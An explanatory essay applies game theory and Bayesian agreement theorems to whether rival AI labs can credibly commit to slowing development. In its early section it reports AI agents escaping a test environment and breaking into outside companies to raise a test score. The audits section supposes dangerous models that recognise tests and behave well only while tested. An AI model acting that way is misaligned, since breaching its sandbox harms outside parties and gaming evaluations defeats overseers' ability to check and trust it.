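# Can Rival AI Labs Make Credible Commitments Without Shared Priors or Vocabulary?

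## The labs, their promises and the terms needed

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest existing level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and they are rivals. In 2026 their leaders began promising publicly to slow down, or add safeguards, as their models grew more capable. Most of these promises depend on the other labs doing the same, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and influence to one that does not. Each lab therefore has to judge whether it can believe the others' promises.

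Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has long dealt with promises between rivals. Two features of the AI industry make its standard answers hard to apply. First, the labs disagree about how likely a disaster is. The best-known theorem on how rational people come to agree, proved by Robert Aumann in 1976, assumes that everyone starts from the same probabilities. Second, the labs lack a settled vocabulary. When four lab heads endorsed a slower pace in September, Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reserved judgement on whether they meant the same thing by "slow" or by "oversight". OpenAI and Anthropic have since disagreed about how to measure a model's capability in order to limit it.

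The promises and proposals came within about four months. In late July Nolan (2026) reported, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that employees of those companies had asked the United States government to help build tools for slowing AI down, should that become necessary. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the call. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact on self-policing that President Donald Trump called "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed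 that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives Anthropic's loss figures and lists objections to basing a limit on loss.

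The labs call this pacing, by which Amodei means building AI slowly enough that companies have time to make their models safe and outside evaluators have time to confirm it. He adds that it does not mean halting training. His plan has three steps. A lab can take the first alone by giving a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps to its safety practices and commitments. Anthropic promised this without waiting for others, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In the second step, all the frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The third step requires governments to take part, including authoritarian ones.

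In OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, Altman and Brockman also want the labs to act together by agreeing on capability thresholds and showing, before passing each one, that enough safeguards are in place. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first threshold should lie, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. A company can already let evaluators into its offices, but it cannot keep to a common limit until one exists.

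### Beliefs, talk and promises

A *prior* is the probability a party gives to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability it gives afterwards. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, in pursuit of a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Amodei writes that this incident and the speed at which AI had advanced since the summer helped convince him that the industry must slow down. His prior was the probability he gave to a catastrophe before he learned of the break-ins, and his posterior was the probability he gave after taking them into account. Bayes' rule says that the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood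 ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Both terms are relative to the evidence in question, so Amodei's posterior in September is his prior for whatever happens next.

Parties have a *common prior* if they start from the same probabilities, so that they differ only because they have seen different information. Suppose that OpenAI's staff and Anthropic's staff give different probabilities to another escape like the one in July. If they have a common prior, the whole difference comes from information that only one side has, such as internal logs, and it would vanish if they shared everything. If they have different starting probabilities, which economists call *heterogeneous priors*, they could read every log together and still disagree.

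A fact is *common knowledge* in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. By the evening of 12 September it was common knowledge, or very nearly, among the four lab heads that all of them had endorsed a slower pace, since each had done so in public and the last three were replying to the first. Whether each of them would act on that endorsement remained private. OpenAI's loss figures were not common knowledge either until Pachocki published them.

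*Cheap talk* covers statements that bind nobody and that speakers lose nothing by making. Altman's post that day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", is an example. Cheap talk can be sincere, but a listener learns little from it if the speaker would have had reason to say the same thing anyway. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, made roughly this complaint the same night. Berkowitz reports that he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise he would take their words for a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the firms they are supposed to restrain. Pachocki's publication of the loss figures was different because it put OpenAI at some disadvantage. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him acknowledging that the figures give competitors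 a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. A company that did not care about shared limits would have had less reason to accept that disadvantage.

A *credible commitment* is a promise that others have reason to expect its maker to keep even when keeping it puts the maker at a disadvantage. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators is an attempt at one. These evaluators can report a broken safety rule, so rivals need not rely on Anthropic's word alone. But the arrangement only lets them report, and they cannot stop a training run. How much their presence reassures a rival depends on how much exposure would hurt Anthropic.

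An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated action if a stated event, the *trigger*, occurs. Pachocki's proposal has this form. In Kaplan's restatement, each lab would commit not to cross a given limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The trigger is a model reaching the limit, and the action is to go no further until the lab has reached the milestone. Loss falls as models improve, so a limit on loss is a floor. Such a promise is vague if either its trigger or its action is vague, and the version that Altman and Brockman put forward does not yet give a number for the trigger.

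### Two labs and one decision

Suppose two labs, A and B, have reached the same level of capability, and each must either continue past it now or pause. Let D be the claim that catastrophe is certain if both labs continue and has a probability of one half if only one does. If D is false, or if both labs pause, there is no catastrophe. Each lab gives D some probability q, which is 0.30 for A and 0.05 for B.

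Each lab loses 100 units if there is a catastrophe. If both labs pause, each loses 2 units from the delay. If only one pauses, the other gains 10 in market position and the lab that paused loses 10. If both continue, neither gains market position. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. We calculate each lab's expected payoff, as the lab sees it, by weighting the loss from catastrophe by the probability that lab assigns to it.

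| What happens | Payoff to a lab with probability q | Lab A (q = 0.30) | Lab B (q = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Both continue | −100q | −30 | −5 |
| It continues alone | 10 − 50q | −5 | 7.5 |
| It pauses alone | −10 − 50q | −25 | −12.5 |

A lab prefers a joint pause to a joint race when −2 is greater than −100q, that is, when q is above 0.02. Both labs' values of q exceed this low threshold.

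A lab choosing for itself faces a different comparison, which depends on what its rival does. If the rival continues, pausing is worth −10 − 50q and continuing is worth −100q, so pausing is better when q exceeds 0.20. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth −2 and continuing is worth 10 − 50q, so pausing is better when q exceeds 0.24. The benefit of pausing is the same in both cases, because it lowers the probability of catastrophe by q/2, which is worth 50q. The thresholds differ because a lab that pauses gives up 10 units of position when its rival continues, but 12 when its rival pauses, made up of a forgone gain of 10 and a loss of 2 from the delay.

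At 0.30, Lab A is above both thresholds, so it pauses whatever B does. Pausing gives it −25 rather than −30 if B continues, and −2 rather than −5 if B pauses. Lab B is below both thresholds, so it continues whatever A does. Continuing gives it −5 rather than −12.5 if A continues, and 7.5 rather than −2 if A pauses. With A paused and B continuing alone, A puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% and B puts it at 2.5%.

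Yet B does prefer a joint pause (−2) to a joint race (−5), so its chief executive could sincerely say in public that the industry ought to slow down while B kept racing. A would learn little about B's beliefs from such a statement. In the table, a lab is better off when its rival pauses, whatever its own choice and whatever its q, so even a lab that thought D almost impossible would have a motive to speak well of pausing. The September endorsements were cheap talk in this sense, which requires no bad faith from anyone.

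By the same arithmetic, a promise by A to pause is *self-enforcing*, meaning that A, given its own beliefs, will want to keep it when the time comes. If B makes the same promise and A relies on it, B stands to gain 9.5 units by breaking it (7.5 instead of −2), so B's promise needs outside enforcement.

Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. That description fits two labs whose probabilities both lie between 0.02 and 0.20, but not A and B. Two copies of B would race, get −5 each, and wish they had both paused. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side can offer its own restraint in exchange for the other's. A, the more worried lab, has less bargaining power than B because B gets A's restraint without giving anything in return. A could threaten to race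 unless B pauses, but carrying out the threat would take A from −25 to −30 by its own estimate, so B has no reason to believe the threat if it knows what A believes.

The two labs could also choose differently because they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. If catastrophe meant a loss of C units instead of 100, the three thresholds would become 2/C, 20/C and 24/C, so a lab's choice depends only on the product of q and C. With its probability still at 0.05, Lab B would pause unconditionally if it considered catastrophe more than 4.8 times as bad as the example assumes. An observer who sees Lab B continue therefore cannot tell whether it thinks catastrophe is unlikely or thinks it would be less bad.

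The example also leaves out everyone except A and B. Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals, chiefly in China, because if they slow any further, projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. In the example, an outsider who keeps going would increase the loss from a joint pause. If that loss rose from 2 to anything above 5, B would prefer a race to a joint pause, and A would no longer respond to a pause by pausing.

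With the original numbers, each lab can choose without knowing the other's probability. Sharing their probabilities honestly would not change the outcome unless it led a lab to revise its own. B would pause voluntarily only if its probability for D rose from 0.05 to above 0.24. By Bayes' rule, that would take evidence more than six times as probable if D is true as if D is false.

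## What the agreement theorem needs and what common knowledge gives

Lab A's probability of 0.30 could be evidence for Lab B. If B's staff think A's staff are competent and honest, they should ask what A has seen that led it to a number six times their own, and A's staff should ask why B's number is so low. Under ideal conditions, this reasoning ends in agreement. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior cannot hold different posteriors for a claim once those posteriors are common knowledge between them, even if they arrived at them from quite different information. He published the result "with some diffidence" because the proof is trivial given the right definitions.

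### The theorem and its proof

The model starts with a finite list of *states*. Each state is a complete description of how the world might be, and exactly one is true. Ann's information divides the states into groups, or *cells*. She learns which cell contains the true state and nothing more. Bob's information divides the same states into different cells. An event is a set of states, and it has happened if the true state belongs to the set.

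Ann knows an event if her cell lies inside it. She knows that Bob knows it if every cell of Bob's that overlaps hers lies inside it, because, as far as she knows, Bob could be in any of those cells. Each further level of "Ann knows that Bob knows that ..." adds the cells that overlap those already included. Let R be the set of states reachable from the true state by moving repeatedly between overlapping cells. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains R.

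This definition doesn't involve probabilities, so two labs with very different priors can have common knowledge of a published loss figure, a signed document or each other's stated estimates of risk. Aumann introduces probabilities only when he turns to posteriors. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for some event X is a and Bob's is b.

1. Since this is common knowledge, Ann's posterior is a and Bob's is b at every state in R.
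2. R consists of whole cells of Ann's. In each of them, the prior probability she gives to the part inside X is a times the prior probability she gives to the cell, which is just what a posterior of a means.
3. Adding up over these cells, her prior probability for the part of R inside X is a times her prior probability for R. So a is the probability her prior gives to X on the sole information that the true state lies in R.
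4. R also consists of whole cells of Bob's, so b is the probability his prior gives to X on that same information.
5. If Ann and Bob have the same prior, a and b are the same number.

Only step 5 uses the common prior. Steps 1 to 4 show that once two parties' posteriors are common knowledge, each posterior is that party's prior updated on the same public information, R. Any remaining gap between the posteriors therefore comes from the priors, not from private information.

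Labs A and B have a problem before step 1. Aumann observes that two people make their posteriors common knowledge by telling each other and trusting what they hear. In the worked example, each lab is better off when its rival pauses, so B has some reason to suspect A of exaggerating the danger. It may therefore be common knowledge that A has published the figure 0.30, but not that A believes it.

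Agreement would not necessarily produce a pause either. If the labs shared a prior and an honest exchange brought both to 0.10, both would continue, including A, which would have paused at 0.30. Both would pause without a promise only if they agreed on a number above 0.24.

### An exchange with nine states

Posteriors seldom start out as common knowledge. John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that people can make them common knowledge by taking turns announcing their current probabilities. After each announcement, the listener discards the states in which the speaker would have given a different number. If there are finitely many states, this process must stop, and two people with a common prior then agree.

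The standard illustration has nine equally likely states. Ann's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and Bob's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. X is the event {3, 4}, and the true state is 1. Ann therefore knows only that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and Bob knows only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4.

Ann speaks first and says 1/3. She would have said 0 in {7, 8, 9}, so those states drop out. Bob says 1/2, since two of his four states are in X. He would have said 0 in his middle cell, where only 5 and 6 remain, so those drop out too. Ann repeats 1/3. If the true state were 4, she would now know it and say 1, so 4 drops out. That leaves Bob with 1, 2 and 3, and he moves to 1/3.

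| Speaker | States still open to both before the announcement | Announcement, equal weights | Announcement, Bob weights state 3 four times as heavily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1–9 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bob | 1–6 | 1/2 | 5/7 |
| Ann | 1–4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bob | 1–3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Ann | 1–3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Ann and Bob each knew the other's posterior before anybody spoke. Every state Ann considered possible lies in Bob's first cell, where he would say 1/2, and Bob could work out that Ann would say 1/3 whether she was in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. So neither learned anything new about the other's posterior from the first two announcements. But those announcements made the posteriors public, which is why Bob learned something from Ann's second 1/3 that he had not learned from her first. Aumann gives a similar four-state example to show that knowing each other's posteriors is not enough for his theorem.

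The only change in the last column of the table is that Bob starts with a weight of 4 on state 3 and 1 on every other state. Ann knows this, since otherwise she could not interpret his announcements. The same states drop out in the same order. At the end both know only that the true state is 1, 2 or 3, yet Ann says 1/3 and Bob says 2/3. Their disagreement is common knowledge, and further talk will not change it because neither has observed anything that separates the three remaining states. They could bet against each other at even odds and both expect to win.

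Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) prove in *Rational Dialogues* that an outsider cannot tell the two cases apart from any finite transcript. Any sequence of announcements could be the opening of an exchange between two rational people with a common prior, provided that nobody disagrees with a speaker who has claimed certainty. In one of their examples, the first speaker says 3/4 every time, while the second says 1/4 twice and then jumps to 3/4. The cases are contrived, because they construct the states to fit the conversation, so a long stalemate between two labs would still be some evidence of different priors, though not proof.

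A probability alone also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In Aumann's example, two people toss a coin of unknown bias, and they start out treating every bias as equally likely. If each tosses once, and one gets a head and the other a tail, their posteriors for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3, and both move to 1/2 when they hear each other's number. They would also arrive at 2/3 and 1/3 if each tossed four times and one got three heads and the other three tails. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, exchanging numbers once may not be enough, and they have to keep announcing revised estimates until they agree.

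People can also agree without learning what their combined evidence would show. In a LessWrong review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that the two rolls match. Each says one sixth whatever they rolled, and this is common knowledge, so they agree at once. If either had revealed their roll, the other would have known whether the rolls matched. Labs that exchanged only risk estimates could likewise agree on a low figure, even if both would have been alarmed had they read their incident logs side by side.

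### Do rational people have to share a prior?

Economists call the common prior assumption the Harsanyi doctrine, after John Harsanyi, who argued in 1968 that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Aumann's 1976 theorem relies on this assumption, but he wrote that the result might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions plainly disagree about probabilities. He did not think this evidence conclusive, because such people may still suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning or of disregarding unpleasant information. Rival companies can easily have both suspicions. Lab A's staff may think that Lab B's staff have a commercial reason to overlook bad news, and Lab B's staff may think that Lab A hires alarmists.

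Stephen Morris made the best-known case against the doctrine in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995). He asked why economists allow people to differ in their tastes without explanation but not in their probabilities. The usual axioms of rational choice require each person to have coherent probabilities but don't restrict how one person's compare with another's. On this view, Lab B's low starting probability is no more a mistake than a person's dislike of risk.

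Faruk Gul raised a different difficulty in 1998. In many situations the parties have always had some private information, and the "prior" is something a theorist constructs afterwards to represent their beliefs. Gul asked what it could mean for such a construction to be common, and why anybody should expect it to be. The objection fits AI labs well, since their staffs never started from the same information. Aumann defended the assumption in a reply that year, saying it expresses the view that differences in probability should reflect differences in information. The assumption can also be stated without imagining an earlier moment. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describe people as having common priors if they would believe the same thing given the same information. That is a claim about how people are disposed to think now, and it may be true or false of two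 labs.

Hanson went on to ask where priors come from. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, summarises an argument by Hanson and Cowen. Suppose two people's priors differ because they had different careers, friends or kindergarten teachers. If we go back to before those influences and treat them as information, the two people started from the same prior. Taken to its limit, this leaves only genetic differences, and it is odd to trust an opinion that you would have reversed had your genes been different. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson makes the argument precise by modelling people's beliefs about how they and others came by their priors. He concludes that rational people who agree closely enough about those origins must have the same priors.

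If worried researchers tend to join Lab A and relaxed ones Lab B, each lab's starting probability partly reflects whom it hired, which is not evidence about whether D is true. By Hanson's standard, both labs should then trust their starting probabilities less. But he does not say what probability they should adopt instead, and two labs could accept his whole argument and still disagree about that. The dispute is also about what people ought to believe, while a lab deciding whether to rely on a promise has to predict what its rival actually believes. The rival may fall short of Harsanyi's standard or reject it.

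### Agreement with less than a common prior

Aaronson keeps the common prior and asks how much communication and computation agreement requires. For two people to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, they need to exchange on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. Two labs that wanted to come within five percentage points of each other with 90% probability would need about 4,000 messages, up to a constant factor, and each message could be as short as two bits. Aaronson's procedure for people with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he concedes is not practical. He also assumes that the parties are honest and that each knows how the other's information is organised. He concludes that the length of the conversation is a smaller obstacle to agreement than he first suspected, which turns attention back to the priors.

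Ordinary arguments are far from this ideal, as one of his examples shows. Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice says 90%. If they are honest and share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. Likewise, Lab A, having announced 0.30, should expect B to move to about 0.30. If A's leaders expect B to move by only a point or two, they do not believe that the two labs meet the theorem's conditions.

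In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) replace the common prior with a record of accuracy, so neither party needs a prior at all. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, on the days when she says 30%, the event happens 30% of the time. Collina and colleagues also require her forecasts to be unbiased on the days when the other party had just announced any particular number. If both parties meet this condition over enough days, then on all but a fraction δ of those days their forecasts come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds of talk. Their final forecasts are also more accurate than their first ones.

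The method requires both parties to learn at the end of each day what happened, and its guarantee covers the series as a whole. Two labs could use it for something that recurs, such as whether a new model tries to evade its monitor in a standard test, but not for a catastrophe that happens at most once, because they could not build up a record of calibration on it. For a single question, Collina and colleagues return to assuming two Bayesians with a shared and correct prior. They also offer a version in which the parties exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities, but it assumes that both parties judge the actions by the same utility function, and rival labs have different ones.

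Aran Nayebi drops the common prior for single questions as well, in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) and its revised version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026). Each party begins with its own prior. The parties announce their expectations in turn, and each announcement may rule out states that the listeners had considered possible. They continue until some common prior could have produced their posteriors, then all adopt that prior and proceed as Aaronson's agents do. For N parties and D states, Nayebi puts the number of messages needed to reach a common prior at no more than a constant multiple of N²D.

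This step does not always work. Nayebi's proof relies on a lemma that, as long as the parties disagree, some message will soon surprise one of them and rule out some of the states it considers possible. The lemma is correct, and close to Aumann's theorem, when the parties share a prior, but Ann and Bob are a counterexample when they don't. After their exchange they still disagree, 1/3 against 2/3, and each can predict everything the other will say. N²D is 36 in their case, but no number of messages would bring them to agreement. Ann considers states 1, 2 and 3 equally likely, Bob considers state 3 four times as likely as either of the others, and no single prior could produce both opinions. So Nayebi's method brings parties to agreement when their private information happens to separate the states about which their priors conflict. Otherwise one party would have to give up its prior for some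 reason other than evidence.

Partial agreement is a more realistic prospect for rival labs than full agreement. Mailath and a co-author studied people who exchange beliefs in the way Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe but reason with different, incomplete models of the world. They learn from each other but seldom agree completely. That may be enough for rival labs, because a lab that relies on a promise has to predict its rival's conduct but doesn't have to share its opinions.

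### What a public statement can do

Suppose that each of two labs gets 4 if both pause, 0 if it pauses alone, and 3 if it continues, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. A lab that thinks its rival will pause with probability p expects 4p from pausing and 3 from continuing, so it will pause only if p is at least 3/4. So the labs will both pause or both continue, depending on which they expect of each other. Both prefer a joint pause, so only a lack of confidence in each other can prevent it.

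Labs A and B are not in an assurance game, because B gains by racing while A pauses. If a penalty took away the 10 units that a lab gains by continuing alone, B would get −2 from a joint pause and −2.5 from continuing alone. If A continued, B would get −5 from continuing and −12.5 from pausing. B would therefore want to pause only if it were about 94% sure that A would. A, whose probability of catastrophe is 0.30, would still pause whatever B did. If B knew A's probability, it could count on A to pause and do the same, even if it didn't share A's fear of catastrophe.

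It is harder to say how confident private assurances can make two labs. Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) describes two players who exchange automatic confirmations over an unreliable line. In a version adapted to the assurance game, pausing is worthwhile only if a rare warning sign has appeared, and only one lab, the sender, can see it. When the sign appears, the sender's computer e-mails the rival's, which confirms receipt. The sender's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost.

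If the rival hears nothing, there was probably no sign, in which case the sender will continue, so the rival continues too. If the sender saw the sign but received no confirmation, either its message or the confirmation was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, at 50.3%, because a confirmation can be lost only if the message arrived. If the message was lost, the rival has heard nothing and will continue. The sender therefore puts the probability that the rival will pause below one half, well short of 3/4, and continues. The same reasoning applies to a rival whose confirmation brought no reply, then to a sender one step further on, and so on. However many messages get through, neither lab pauses.

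Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real people would act like this after a long exchange. But the logic shows that many layers of "I know that you know" can fail to have the same effects as common knowledge. Bach and Cabessa similarly prove that people with a common prior may hold different posteriors if they have only the limit of ever-higher levels of mutual knowledge.

In the same year Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, proposed a weaker condition that people can meet in practice. An event is *common p-belief* if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. No number of e-mails in Rubinstein's game makes the warning sign common p-belief for any p of one half or more, because the lab that sent the last message always doubts that it arrived. But suppose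 there is a single public announcement, and each lab independently has a 99% chance of seeing it. Whenever both have seen it, each is 99% sure that the other has, so the announcement is common 0.99-belief. That is more than enough for both labs to pause in an assurance game with a threshold of 3/4, provided that each expects the other to treat the announcement as the signal to pause. They could still both ignore it, since a joint race remains stable.

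Monderer and Samet also showed that Aumann's theorem holds approximately when common knowledge is weakened to common p-belief. If people have a common prior and their posteriors are common p-belief, the posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). Lab A's and Lab B's probabilities differ by 0.25, so if the labs shared a prior, these probabilities could be common p-belief only for p up to 0.875.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

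The employees' statement that Nolan reported in July is a good test of what publicity can achieve. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

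Schulman was right on that point. The signatories say that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that there is a real risk of losing control of the results, and that competition pushes each company not to slow down alone. Many of them had probably believed this for some time and suspected that their counterparts elsewhere did too. After 28 July, each named signatory could see the other names and assume that the others had seen theirs. In the nine-state exchange, Bob changed his mind only after he and Ann had announced what both already knew. A research chief who had thought it useless to raise the subject with a rival might likewise have changed his or her mind after the letter. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, treated the amount of support as evidence in itself and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

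The public list revealed less about anonymous signatories. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy on 28 July, when 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. A rival could learn from their signatures how widespread the concern was, but not whether anyone who decides on training runs shared it. Willison (2026) reported a total of 1,324 signatories in early August.

The signatories did not make their probabilities common knowledge, so Aumann's theorem does not apply. They write of "a real risk" without giving a number. The leaders of both A and B could sign in good conscience, so A could not tell from B's signature whether B's probability was 0.05 or 0.30.

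They did not make any lab's intentions common knowledge either. The signatories ask for pacing tools because society "may need the option to buy time", but they name no trigger and no action that a company would take. The individual comments carry a notice that their writers speak in a personal capacity.

In the assurance game, a lab that starts out thinking its rival is 50% likely to pause needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 3 to reach the required 3/4. A signature would be that strong only if labs that would pause were at least three times as likely to sign as labs that would not. Signing was close to cheap talk, so the real ratio was probably much nearer to 1. Schulman also said he would like the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. A lab that didn't intend to pause would have less reason to spend its researchers'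 time on that work than to let them sign a letter.

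## Why more evidence may not bring the labs together

The employees' letter showed each lab that people at the others were worried, but it contained no new evidence about the danger itself. Audits, incidents and new models keep providing such evidence, and every lab sees much of it. Two labs with different priors might therefore come to agree by watching the same events for long enough.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem in 1962 that encourages the hope that more evidence will bring the labs together. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states the theorem for two parties who start from different priors and observe the same sequence of events. If they agree about which events have probability zero, their opinions *merge*, meaning that the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any future event shrinks towards zero as they observe more.

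Suppose Ann and Bob watch a coin of unknown bias. Ann starts out treating every bias as equally likely, while Bob starts with the beliefs Ann would have after seeing eight heads in a row. Before the first toss, Ann gives heads a probability of 50% and Bob gives it 90%. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, they give it 60.0% and 60.3%. But if Bob had begun certain that the coin was fair, he would have stayed at 50% however many tosses he saw. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that, for opinions to converge, it is essentially necessary that each party give some probability, however small, to whatever the other thinks possible.

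The theorem puts no limit on how long agreement can take, and it concerns predictions about what the parties will later observe. Labs can observe test results, but they can't observe whether D, the claim that racing leads to catastrophe, is true until it is too late for the answer to help. They have to infer it from the test results, which requires a view on what those results mean.

### Ten clean audits

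Suppose that Labs A and B put the same model through ten independent audits. Both labs think a safe model would pass each audit with probability 0.95, but they disagree about dangerous models. A thinks a dangerous model would pass each audit with probability 0.9, because it can recognise a test and behave well until the test is over. B thinks the probability is 0.5.

The model passes all ten. A safe model does so with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A estimates that a dangerous model does so with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and B estimates 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. By Bayes' rule, A multiplies its odds on D by 0.58 and B multiplies its odds by 0.0016.

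| Audit results | A's probability of D | B's probability of D |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 2 passes out of 2 | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| 10 passes out of 10 | 0.20 | 0.00009 |
| 7 passes out of 10 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 90 passes out of 100 | 0.77 | practically 0 |

Ten passes reassure both labs, but they reassure B far more. A's probability was six times B's before the audits and about 2,300 times B's afterwards. Neither lab has made an arithmetic error or ignored evidence.

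The audits also change what the labs want. B prefers a joint pause to a joint race only while its probability is above 0.02, so it no longer wants one after the second pass. A would have paused alone before the audits, but its probability ends at 0.1997, just below the lower of its two thresholds, so it would now continue whatever B did. Both labs therefore race, although A still thinks racing has about a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe.

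More audits can push the labs further apart. If the model passes 90 out of 100 audits, that is exactly the rate A expected of a dangerous model. For B, 90% is much closer to the 95% it expected of a safe model than to the 50% it expected of a dangerous one. Each similar batch of results makes A more certain that the model is dangerous and B more certain that it is safe.

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't cover this case, because B assigned zero probability to a long-run pass rate of 90%. Suppose B corrects this by allowing a 1% chance that safe models pass at that rate and a 1% chance that dangerous ones do. Suppose A also allows a 1% chance that safe models pass at that rate, but is 99% sure that dangerous ones do. After enough audits, both labs will predict that the model passes its next audit with probability 0.9, as the theorem implies. But they will still disagree about whether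 the model is dangerous. B considers a 90% pass rate equally likely for safe and dangerous models, so its probability that the model is dangerous returns to the original 0.05, while A's goes to about 0.98.

### Small doubts about what a result means

A and B began with very different ideas of how dangerous models behave, but even labs with nearly the same ideas could end up with very different opinions. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) proved that, however small the parties' doubts about what the signals mean, those doubts could take a form that would leave the parties far apart even after endless shared observations. Both parties would expect this from the start.

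Their binary example also applies to audits. Ann initially gives a model a 1/3 chance of being safe, and Bob gives it 2/3. Each is 99% sure that the audits are informative, meaning that a safe model passes at a certain rate and a dangerous model fails at the same rate. Ann expects that rate to be within half a percentage point of 80%, and Bob within half a point of 82%. Both leave a 1% chance that the audits are uninformative about safety, in which case any pass rate could turn up.

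After thousands of audits, the pass rate settles at 80%. Ann is more than 99.9% sure that the model is safe. Bob had expected 82% or 18%, so he concludes that the audits are uninformative and goes back to 2/3. If the rate had settled at 82%, Bob would have been convinced and Ann would have gone back to 1/3. Before the first audit, Ann could predict that she would probably learn the truth and Bob probably wouldn't, and Bob could predict the reverse.

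Acemoglu and colleagues use the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme to defend the general idea that results can undermine faith in a test, though losing faith over two percentage points may seem perverse. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and at three sites it looks conclusive. If the inspectors find residue everywhere in the country, they will start to suspect their instruments. An unbroken run of clean audits could likewise make a lab doubt its auditors.

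However, the theorem shows only that some small doubts have this effect. In a standard version of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues found that disagreement lasts when the parties' doubts fall off slowly, so that they take very surprising pass rates fairly seriously. The parties still reach agreement when their doubts fall off as quickly as the tails of a normal distribution. The paper also shows that parties with small enough doubts come close to agreement for a long period before they drift apart. No lab will run an endless series of audits, so that period may be all that matters in practice. But this is little help to A and B, because their figures of 0.9 and 0.5 for a dangerous model are far apart to begin with.

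### Waiting to persuade

A party that expects the evidence to prove it right has a reason to delay concessions. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) models this with two players dividing a dollar. In each round, one player is chosen at random to make an offer. If the other refuses it, they go on to the next round, where the dollar is worth slightly less to both. Making offers gives a player bargaining power, and each player expects to be chosen more often than the other thinks likely. They disagree because they start from different priors, not because either has private information, and they learn by watching who is chosen.

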